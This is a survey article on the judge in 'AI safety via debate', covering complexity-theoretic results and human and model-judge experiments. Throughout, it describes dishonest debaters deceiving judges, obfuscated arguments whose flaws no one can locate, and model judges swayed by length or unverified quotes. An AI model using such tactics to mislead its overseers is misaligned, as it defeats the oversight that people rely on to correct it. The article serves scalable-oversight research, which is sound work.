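# The judge in AI safety via debate

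## What the judge does and what the theory assumes about it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question, and a judge reads the argument and decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a more capable AI system.

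Methods such as debate are needed because of the way developers train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. Someone who cannot follow a thousand-page proof can still rate it, but training on that rating pushes the model towards proofs that look right, whether or not they are. Proponents of debate hope that a person who would never have found the flaw in such a proof can recognise it once a system as capable as the proof's author points it out.

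### The game from the judge's side

The judge starts with a question and two answers, one from each debater. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. At the end, the judge names a winner, following an instruction such as to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other.

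Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, recommend Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The answer that seems right to the judge has now changed twice, so the debate does not end as soon as the matter seems clear. It runs until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, since dropping an answer concedes the game. The judge therefore hears a single line of argument and learns about other relevant considerations only indirectly, from the fact that neither debater thought them worth raising.

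The judge's verdict is a training signal. Over many debates, each system learns to give answers and arguments that win. If the answers that win are also correct, a user of the trained system can take its first answer without running a debate.

In the original proposal, the judge is a person. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts and using it to decide most debates. They argue that this model can be less capable than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. This comes close to assuming what they need to prove. Many experiments use a weaker language model as a cheap substitute for a human judge.

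The theory rests on the 2018 paper's central claim that telling a successful lie in a debate is harder than exposing one. Where this holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats whether it holds as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. The rules don't require anyone to lie, and both debaters may defend the same answer. However, experimenters usually assign an honest debater to argue for the correct answer and a dishonest debater to argue for an incorrect one. They then measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge chooses the correct answer.

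A judge's accuracy in debate is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as direct answering or consultancy. In direct answering, the judge answers the question without help from a stronger system. In consultancy, a single expert argues to the judge unopposed for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen by coin toss, so a judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time. In the "open" versions of consultancy and debate, the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would give itself.

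A judge can be "weaker" than the debaters in two ways. The judge may lack evidence because the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot, a setup known as information asymmetry. Or the judge may see everything the debaters see but know less or reason less well. In 2018 few AI systems outperformed people at anything one could debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed using the first kind of weakness as a substitute for the second. The substitution is convenient but assumes a lot, because a judge who hasn't read a document can still understand a sentence quoted from it, while a judge who can't follow the reasoning gets much less from the quotation. The theory of debate is about the second kind of judge, one with too little computing time to work out the answer.

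### What a limited judge can decide in principle

To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists consider such algorithms fast. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one powerful system gives it an answer and supporting evidence to check, it can answer the questions in the larger class NP, which are typically puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify.

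A debate adds a reply from Bob, so Alice now wins only if she can make a statement that gets the judge to side with her whatever Bob answers. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply" to this condition. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. Complexity theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

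Counting primes shows how a debate can settle a question that takes a lot of work with very little judging. Suppose Alice says that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is false. She must then split the count for that half, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True counts | Bob picks |
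|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. In the whole debate the judge has done four additions and one primality test. Alice could not avoid losing, because a false total always has at least one false half for Bob to pick. If she had said 6 and split it truthfully, every half would have been true. Debate reduces the judge's work more on larger problems. For numbers up to 1,000 binary digits long, the debate takes about a thousand splits, while a judge checking the numbers one at a time would have to check 2 to the power of 1,000 of them.

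### What this asks of the judge

Irving and colleagues describe the judges in their model as "limited but free of error". In the prime game, this means getting every addition right. A judge who gets one addition in a hundred wrong would complete a thousand without a mistake about four times in 100,000. The debater hurt by a mistake can point it out, which limits the damage. Mistakes in arithmetic are easier to correct than those in an ordinary debate, where the judge must decide whether a statement is true and useful. A judge who misapplies that rule may not recognise the correction either. The PSPACE result holds even if the judge can take in only a few statements of a long debate at a time, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people would make more mistakes judging this way.

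The judge must also let one refuted point decide the debate. This allows a single line of argument to stand for a whole tree of them, but it goes against the habits of competitive debating, where speakers are penalized for leaving some of the opponent's arguments unanswered. If Bob makes one moving point and one dull point, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge has to rule against Bob even if still moved by the other. Explicit instructions may be enough to get judges to do this when each point is supposed to be certain. They help less when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, where one bad piece should not defeat the whole case. The proposed remedy is for debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only for overconfidence. The judge then has to weigh probabilities, which people often find hard.

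The judge may also have to check steps whose terms the judge does not understand. Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof in category theory. The debaters agree that "the free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she has contradicted herself, because the inference is valid whatever the terms mean. Much expert reasoning is different, since a doctor's or an engineer's conclusion often depends on what the terms refer to and on experience with the things themselves. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

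The theory also makes a more general demand, that the judge be capable enough. The PSPACE result suggests that above some threshold of ability, a judge no longer limits the debaters. The paper leaves open whether people are above this threshold. It gives their prior beliefs as a reason for doubt and suggests that panels of judges might help. The threshold presumably varies by subject. Anyone who can add and can test whether small numbers are prime is above it for counting primes, but the theorem cannot be used to locate it for a legal or moral question, because nobody has written the rules for judging those as an algorithm.

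### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even a judge who met all of the theory's demands could pick the wrong winner if the debaters had limited computing power. In the prime game, the judge never needed to know which half of a range had the false count, because Bob knew. For numbers of a thousand binary digits, Bob could know this only by counting astronomically many primes, which the theorem allows by giving debaters unlimited computing power. Without it, he might be sure that the total was wrong but have to guess where the error was. Even in the small example, he would then reach 15 only one time in sixteen. The other fifteen times, the judge would check a true statement, correctly find it true, and award the debate to Alice.

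In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people run into this weakness without any cryptography. They held debates on physics questions with human debaters and human judges. They dealt with several tricks, such as evasive or ambiguous statements, by adding new rules, but had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate. The dishonest debater supports its answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way. After enough rounds the argument probably contains some false premises, and the debater who built it does not know which ones.

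Their simplest illustration, which they call simplistic, uses RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. A fast test proves that the number is not prime, though nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without factoring the number, and so can only object that the argument goes wrong somewhere. The dishonest debater can then make the same objection to the proof behind the fast test.

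An obfuscated argument looks nearly identical to a sound one because almost every step the judge checks is correct. Treating long and delicate arguments as suspect would not solve the problem, because honest explanations of the same physics questions were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. To rule for the honest side at the end points, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. The evidence is strongest for debates with a fixed structure. They found it less clear that obfuscation was worth the effort in free-form debate, where a dishonest debater can use cruder tricks.

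### How much human judgement is needed

Later theoretical work examines how often the judge has to be consulted and what debaters with realistic computing power can achieve. The lowest figures for consultation come from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026). *Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In the paper's basic protocol, Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation, modelled as a circuit of simple logic gates. Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the gate's output and its two inputs, which are one bit each. For a circuit of a trillion gates, the pointer takes about 40 bits, so the judge reads about 43 bits in total.

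The paper proves that the problems judges can decide with a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. For an input of a million bits, it gives a figure of around 20 queries, which is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input. Harder problems can need some multiple of that. The result assumes, as the 2018 work did, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments do not arise. The judge in this result checks logic gates, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number of queries needed would change if some of them were about human values.

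*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. It treats human judgement as a black box that the debaters can predict and the judge can consult. One debater carries out the whole task in writing, the other objects to a single step, and people judge only that step. In the paper's example, debater A reviews studies on caffeine and learning, excludes one, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that its method is flawed. If debater B objects, human raters look at only that study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself takes, and it is more likely to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. After training, the two models still debate, but no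 person takes part, and the user trusts A's output unless B objects.

The number of human judgements this protocol needs does not grow with the length of the task, but it does grow with the square of K, which measures how strongly small shifts in people's answers move the final result. With the constants in the 2023 protocol, K = 1 requires roughly 20 million sampled answers to the disputed question. The proof uses this number, though a practical version might need far fewer.

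The more serious drawback is that A must write out its complete argument in steps that a person could check. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this full argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to go back to splitting claims and exploring only some of the parts, and the problem of obfuscation returns.

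*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of debate designed for this situation, which changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on the size of his error. Suppose she has hidden one false part among ten and does not know which one it is. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part she picks is most likely true, so he is off by only 10 percentage points, and if she repeats the trick one level down, he is off by about one. Alice therefore gets almost no reward for an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself. A human judges only the last round, deciding whether Bob's final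 estimate was right.

Bob's caution can also defeat a sound argument if its conclusion depends on every part being true. The protocol therefore needs an honest Alice to have a stable argument, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in the July 2026 version, after an error was found in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Without stability, a truthful Alice may lose, but false arguments are still not rewarded on average, so the condition limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. The theorem shows that training rewards debaters for being right on nearly all questions, but it does not guarantee a correct verdict in each debate.

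*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed that restriction for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice loses at once if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a part of the argument at random, with probabilities he can calculate from its structure. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and that the claim holds if a majority do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick among her two thirds exposes her at least one time in four. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error would overturn the result, and Bob can have the argument thrown out. Honesty is now the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does.

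The number of human judgements needed depends on the same ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority. Over five levels of splitting, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, and each debate that runs to the end uses one human judgement. A reliable verdict can therefore take thousands of judgements, compared with 9.5 billion to check every end point of an argument with 99 parts at each of five levels. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. For an argument in which every part must hold, such as a mathematical proof, ρ equals the number of parts, and debate no longer reduces the number of judgements needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already suggested sending mathematical steps to a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for the fuzzier ones.

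If conclusions have to be robust in this way, the second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate presupposes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and show that a single untrusted system is sometimes enough. Their main case is a computation whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers in it change. The judge can then check a sample of those answers, along with a proof that the system assembled them properly. The same robustness gives some protection against the judge's own mistakes, which the other protocols either rule out or treat as random noise. But it protects only while the mistakes are few, and a kind of question that people regularly get wrong could easily make up more than a small fraction of a long argument.

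## Judges who have not seen the evidence

These theorems don't show how often a real person or model would pick the right side. To measure this, experimenters need debaters who can answer the question better than the judge, and a reliable answer key. Hiding a source from the judge, as Irving and colleagues had proposed, meets both needs, because the debaters know more than the judge and anyone who has the source can check who was right.

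Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, without using language. The judge was an image classifier that they had trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-black pixels. When the six pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs saw the whole picture. Each claimed a different digit, one of them correctly, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The classifier then decided which digit fitted the six pixels better. Irving and colleagues counted a picture as a win only if the honest program beat all nine possible lies, which it did on 88.9% of the pictures. So the classifier did better with pixels picked by two opponents, one of them trying to mislead it, than with pixels picked at random.

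Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule against revealing black pixels, which stopped an honest program from showing a gap where an 8 would have a stroke. The programs could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, and Irving and colleagues thought debate depended on this. There is no point, for example, in debating whether a coin landed heads if the judge never gets to see it.

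### Reading against the clock

Researchers used QuALITY for experiments in language. It is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge helps little in answering the questions. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and to back each argument with up to three short excerpts. The researchers then gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. The workers could always see the whole story, sometimes alone, sometimes with the excerpts, and sometimes with both the excerpts and the arguments.

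The excerpts improved workers' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had both tempted hurried readers and seemed the most plausible alternative to careful readers. On these questions, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them, but their accuracy was no different from that of the other workers.

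One possible reason was that the writers never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, picked the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Rewarding judges for abstaining when they were unsure made them more cautious, but the arguments still had no effect.

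### Taking the story away

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a positive result from the same set of questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They list three differences that might explain it. Their judges could not see the story at all, whereas Parrish's judges may have learned enough from skimming it that they didn't need the debaters. Their debates had no fixed end, so debaters always had to expect that the opponent could answer a lie. Their judges could also question the debaters.

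Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader without a time limit had got right. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so the judge knew the wording was accurate. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and either asked for another round or ended the debate. In consultancy, the single consultant had twice the space, which kept the amount of text per round the same.

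| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When the debaters and consultants were people, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in a hundred). Michael and colleagues also began collecting consultancies months after the first debates, with a somewhat different group of people. When they adjusted for who was judging, p rose to 0.0487. Still, judges in debates were right 84% of the time after seeing, on average, 3.5% of the story. That is not far below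 the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimate as the ceiling, given that some of the questions were ambiguous.

Consultancy did worse than debate because people are good at misleading someone who has no other source of information. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

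GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was not skilled enough for the format to matter. It quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of its quotations in debates were repeats. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, because its lies were clumsy, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, because it never quite removed their doubts. The lack of a difference between 78% and 80% is therefore weak evidence about debate between capable models.

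### Scoring the judge

Michael and colleagues ranked the judges on a leaderboard by their average score. The score for one debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm rewards candour, since a judge who is 70% sure gets the best average score by reporting 70%. It also punishes misplaced certainty heavily. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores −6.6. The charge for continuing keeps the judge from drawing out the debate until the debaters have quoted the whole story. It is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure gains from another round if it will raise that figure to 92%.

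One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A said, correctly, that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B said he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. In the first round, A quoted a report that police had found the arms and that the Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge leaned towards B, thinking A's evidence had not mentioned arms. A objected that it had, and the judge conceded the point. In the third round, A quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge noticed that all of A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had not disputed any of it.

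| Judge stops after | Probability given to the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 50% | −1.00 |
| Round 1 | 30% | −1.74 |
| Round 2 | 60% | −0.79 |
| Round 3 (actual) | 99% | −0.11 |

Few debates went this well. The average score in human debates was −0.89, barely better than the −1 a judge would have scored by answering 50% at the start and ending the debate there. In the other three conditions, the average score was below −1. Part of the loss came from the penalty for extra rounds, but more of it came from overconfidence. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% would have averaged between −0.7 and −0.8 over debates of this length. The actual judges were right only 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure. Overconfidence matters if developers use verdicts as a training signal, because a confident mistake rewards the dishonest debater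 most.

Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts in human debates and often found several in one debate. In 38% of the wrongly judged debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other, which in "The Cool War" would have produced the wrong verdict. A compulsory second round would prevent this kind of error. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts in all, so each of these percentages represents fewer than ten debates. The most common problem, at 46%, was that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. More skilled debaters should do this less often, but they would presumably also be better at lying.

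### Models as debaters and as judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters and obtained the result that Michael and colleagues had obtained only with human debaters. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. For each turn it wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. Every debate lasted three rounds. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, which again came from the hard part of QuALITY and had two possible answers.

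| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Model judges gained more than people from having a second debater, but they remained less accurate throughout. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed well over half of the accuracy gap between a judge with no information and one with the text. The design also had to compensate for faults in the model judges. They preferred longer arguments, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They sometimes believed quotes that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

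Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters, using different models and different ways of selecting or revising drafts. Debaters won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. Judges were therefore more accurate when the debaters were better at winning, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. They already argued well for right answers, so choosing the most persuasive draft mainly improved their case for wrong ones. The trend comes mostly from model judges, but people were also less accurate when they judged debates between two weaker models.

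This result is encouraging because it suggests that rewarding debaters for winning also favours the truth. But picking the best of 16 drafts puts far less pressure on a judge than training a model over thousands of debates. Khan and colleagues also warn that their debaters had been trained in ways that favour honesty, so models more prone to deceive might behave differently.

Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to human judges' accuracy and slightly lowered that of model judges. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also saw no significant effect from questions in preliminary tests with newer models. Debate worked for Khan and colleagues with a fixed number of rounds and no questions, so its success cannot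 have depended on open-ended debates or questioning. The most likely reason that the later studies found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not is that the later studies hid the story from judges, since a judge who can skim the text has less to gain from help.

Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy better in Khan and colleagues' debates than in Michael and colleagues'. When Khan and colleagues discarded the verdicts of human judges who were less than 75% sure, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that confident verdicts were also more reliable when the debaters had no hidden source. Combining about six people's verdicts on the same question, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates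 from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Someone using debate could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the remaining questions to a panel.

### Finding evidence or judging it

A judge who cannot see the story will do better with almost any honest excerpt from it. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains in these experiments come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments, because debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage. Khan and colleagues' own tests support this. Their model judge was more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue, and less accurate when they could only argue. Parrish and colleagues had seen the same pattern in people, who did best with excerpts and no arguments. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

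Retrieval cannot be the whole explanation, however. The human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment revealed more of the story than the debaters did, 5.8% against 3.5%, yet their judges were less accurate. Those judges lacked the evidence that a dishonest consultant had reason to leave out. In a debate, an opponent looks for that evidence, and the judge can also learn from an opponent's silence, as in "The Cool War". Both sides' quotes in that debate were genuine, and the judge still had to work out which of them answered the question. This is some support for the claim that exposing a lie is easier than getting away with one, but weaker support for the idea that a judge can follow reasoning beyond the judge's own ability, because nothing in these stories was hard to understand once someone had pointed to it.

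The gains also depend on quotes that the judge can trust. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Checking quotes against the text catches invented quotes but not selective ones, which the judge has to rely on the opponent to point out. Outside a reading test, someone must also decide which sources count. A debate about a scientific question might draw on thousands of papers, some of them wrong, and an exact quote from a mistaken paper would pass the same check.

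All of these accuracy figures describe models from 2023. Poor quoting by the honest debater was a factor in 67% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, and later models may well have overcome that weakness. They may also be better at defending a wrong answer, so the old figures are not a reliable guide to how accurate judges would be with newer models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used hidden stories again to train debaters, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used them to develop debating strategies. Hidden stories are convenient because the answer is always somewhere in a text that software can search. But a more capable AI system might know things that it learned from a very large number of examples and that no single passage states. Michael and colleagues give the example of an experienced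 expert's intuition, which a debater might be unable to justify to a judge in a few quotations.

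## Judges who see the same question but know or reason less

A judge who can see everything the debaters see may already be able to answer the question, and two skilled debaters could confuse the judge as easily as help. Debate is then useful only if the judge does better with it than without it. This test is harder and closer to the intended use, because developers can show a supervisor every document an AI system has read but cannot give the supervisor the system's knowledge or reasoning ability.

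### Debate compared with answering alone

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran the broadest test of this kind. They took 128 two-choice questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the judge could not see a source that the debaters could, as in the reading experiments. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered mathematics, logic, college subjects, graduate-level science and questions chosen to test truthfulness. The ninth used images that the judge could also see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

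Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak comparison, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 did better with debate than when it answered directly (p = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after reading a debate than it did alone, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 judged, the difference was not significant.

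Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Even for the two mid-strength judges, the benefit was small or absent, and a single p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence. The results are consistent with a judge needing some minimum ability to benefit from debate, but they do not show what that minimum is.

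Changing the set-up made little difference. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, although in theory the replies should expose lies. Six worked examples did not help. Asking judges to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered their accuracy, possibly because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate when a source was hidden from the judge, but there was no clear trend without a hidden source. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges lacked practice, since developers tune language models to answer questions, not to judge arguments. Training the judges on debates might help, but the study did not test this.

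### When the stronger model chooses its side

A developer would normally ask a model for the answer it believes rather than assign it a wrong one by coin toss. To study this case, Kenton and colleagues selected the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. In open debate, they call the debater defending that answer the protagonist. The protagonist was right on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge and on 71% of the image questions.

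Judges in open consultancy tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they caught a wrong protagonist much more often, but they also rejected a right one more often. Since the protagonist is usually right, a small loss on its right answers can cancel a large gain on its wrong ones. Suppose the protagonist is right 84% of the time, and an opponent's arguments lead the judge to catch 30 more of every 100 wrong answers but reject 6 more of every 100 right ones. Over 100 questions, the judge would gain about five correct verdicts and lose about five. In the actual results, when nothing was hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate overall in both formats, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

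Someone who only wants answers might therefore do just as well by listening to the consultant alone. In training, however, a judge who approves whatever the model already believes will reinforce its mistakes. A developer might accept that the judge will reject some correct answers if it also catches more of those mistakes.

### What the judge has to be able to check

Elasky and colleagues went further and let both debaters choose their positions. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic argued that it was correct or incorrect. The judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The baseline was open consultancy, with a proposer and no critic. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which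 weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score, in points | Correct verdicts with signs of checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
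| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In all five pairings the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge could, but debate helped only in the three where the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those two pairings also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Because both problems appeared together, the experiment cannot show which one matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The size of the gains also depends on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the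 first gain in the table from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, a single independent critique that is much simpler than the long exchange the theory describes. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, which agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found about extra rounds.

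Judges who cannot check the claims of expert models may do better if the models try to resolve their disagreement together instead of debating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed about an expert-level multiple-choice question and exactly one was right. In their cooperative format, the two models look for the premise or step on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. Two small judge models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 62.1% accuracy after these discussions, 49.2% after debates and 19.6% on their own.

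A coin toss between the experts' two answers would be right half the time, so the debates narrowed these judges' options to two but, on average, didn't help them choose. The judges had little to decide in the cooperative format either, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini then adopted their answer more than 99% of the time. Always siding with the better expert would have scored 64.6%, and judges who read separate arguments from two experts who didn't interact scored 57.0%. Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different ability using one pair of experts. The weakest judge did 6.3 points better with cooperation than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate.

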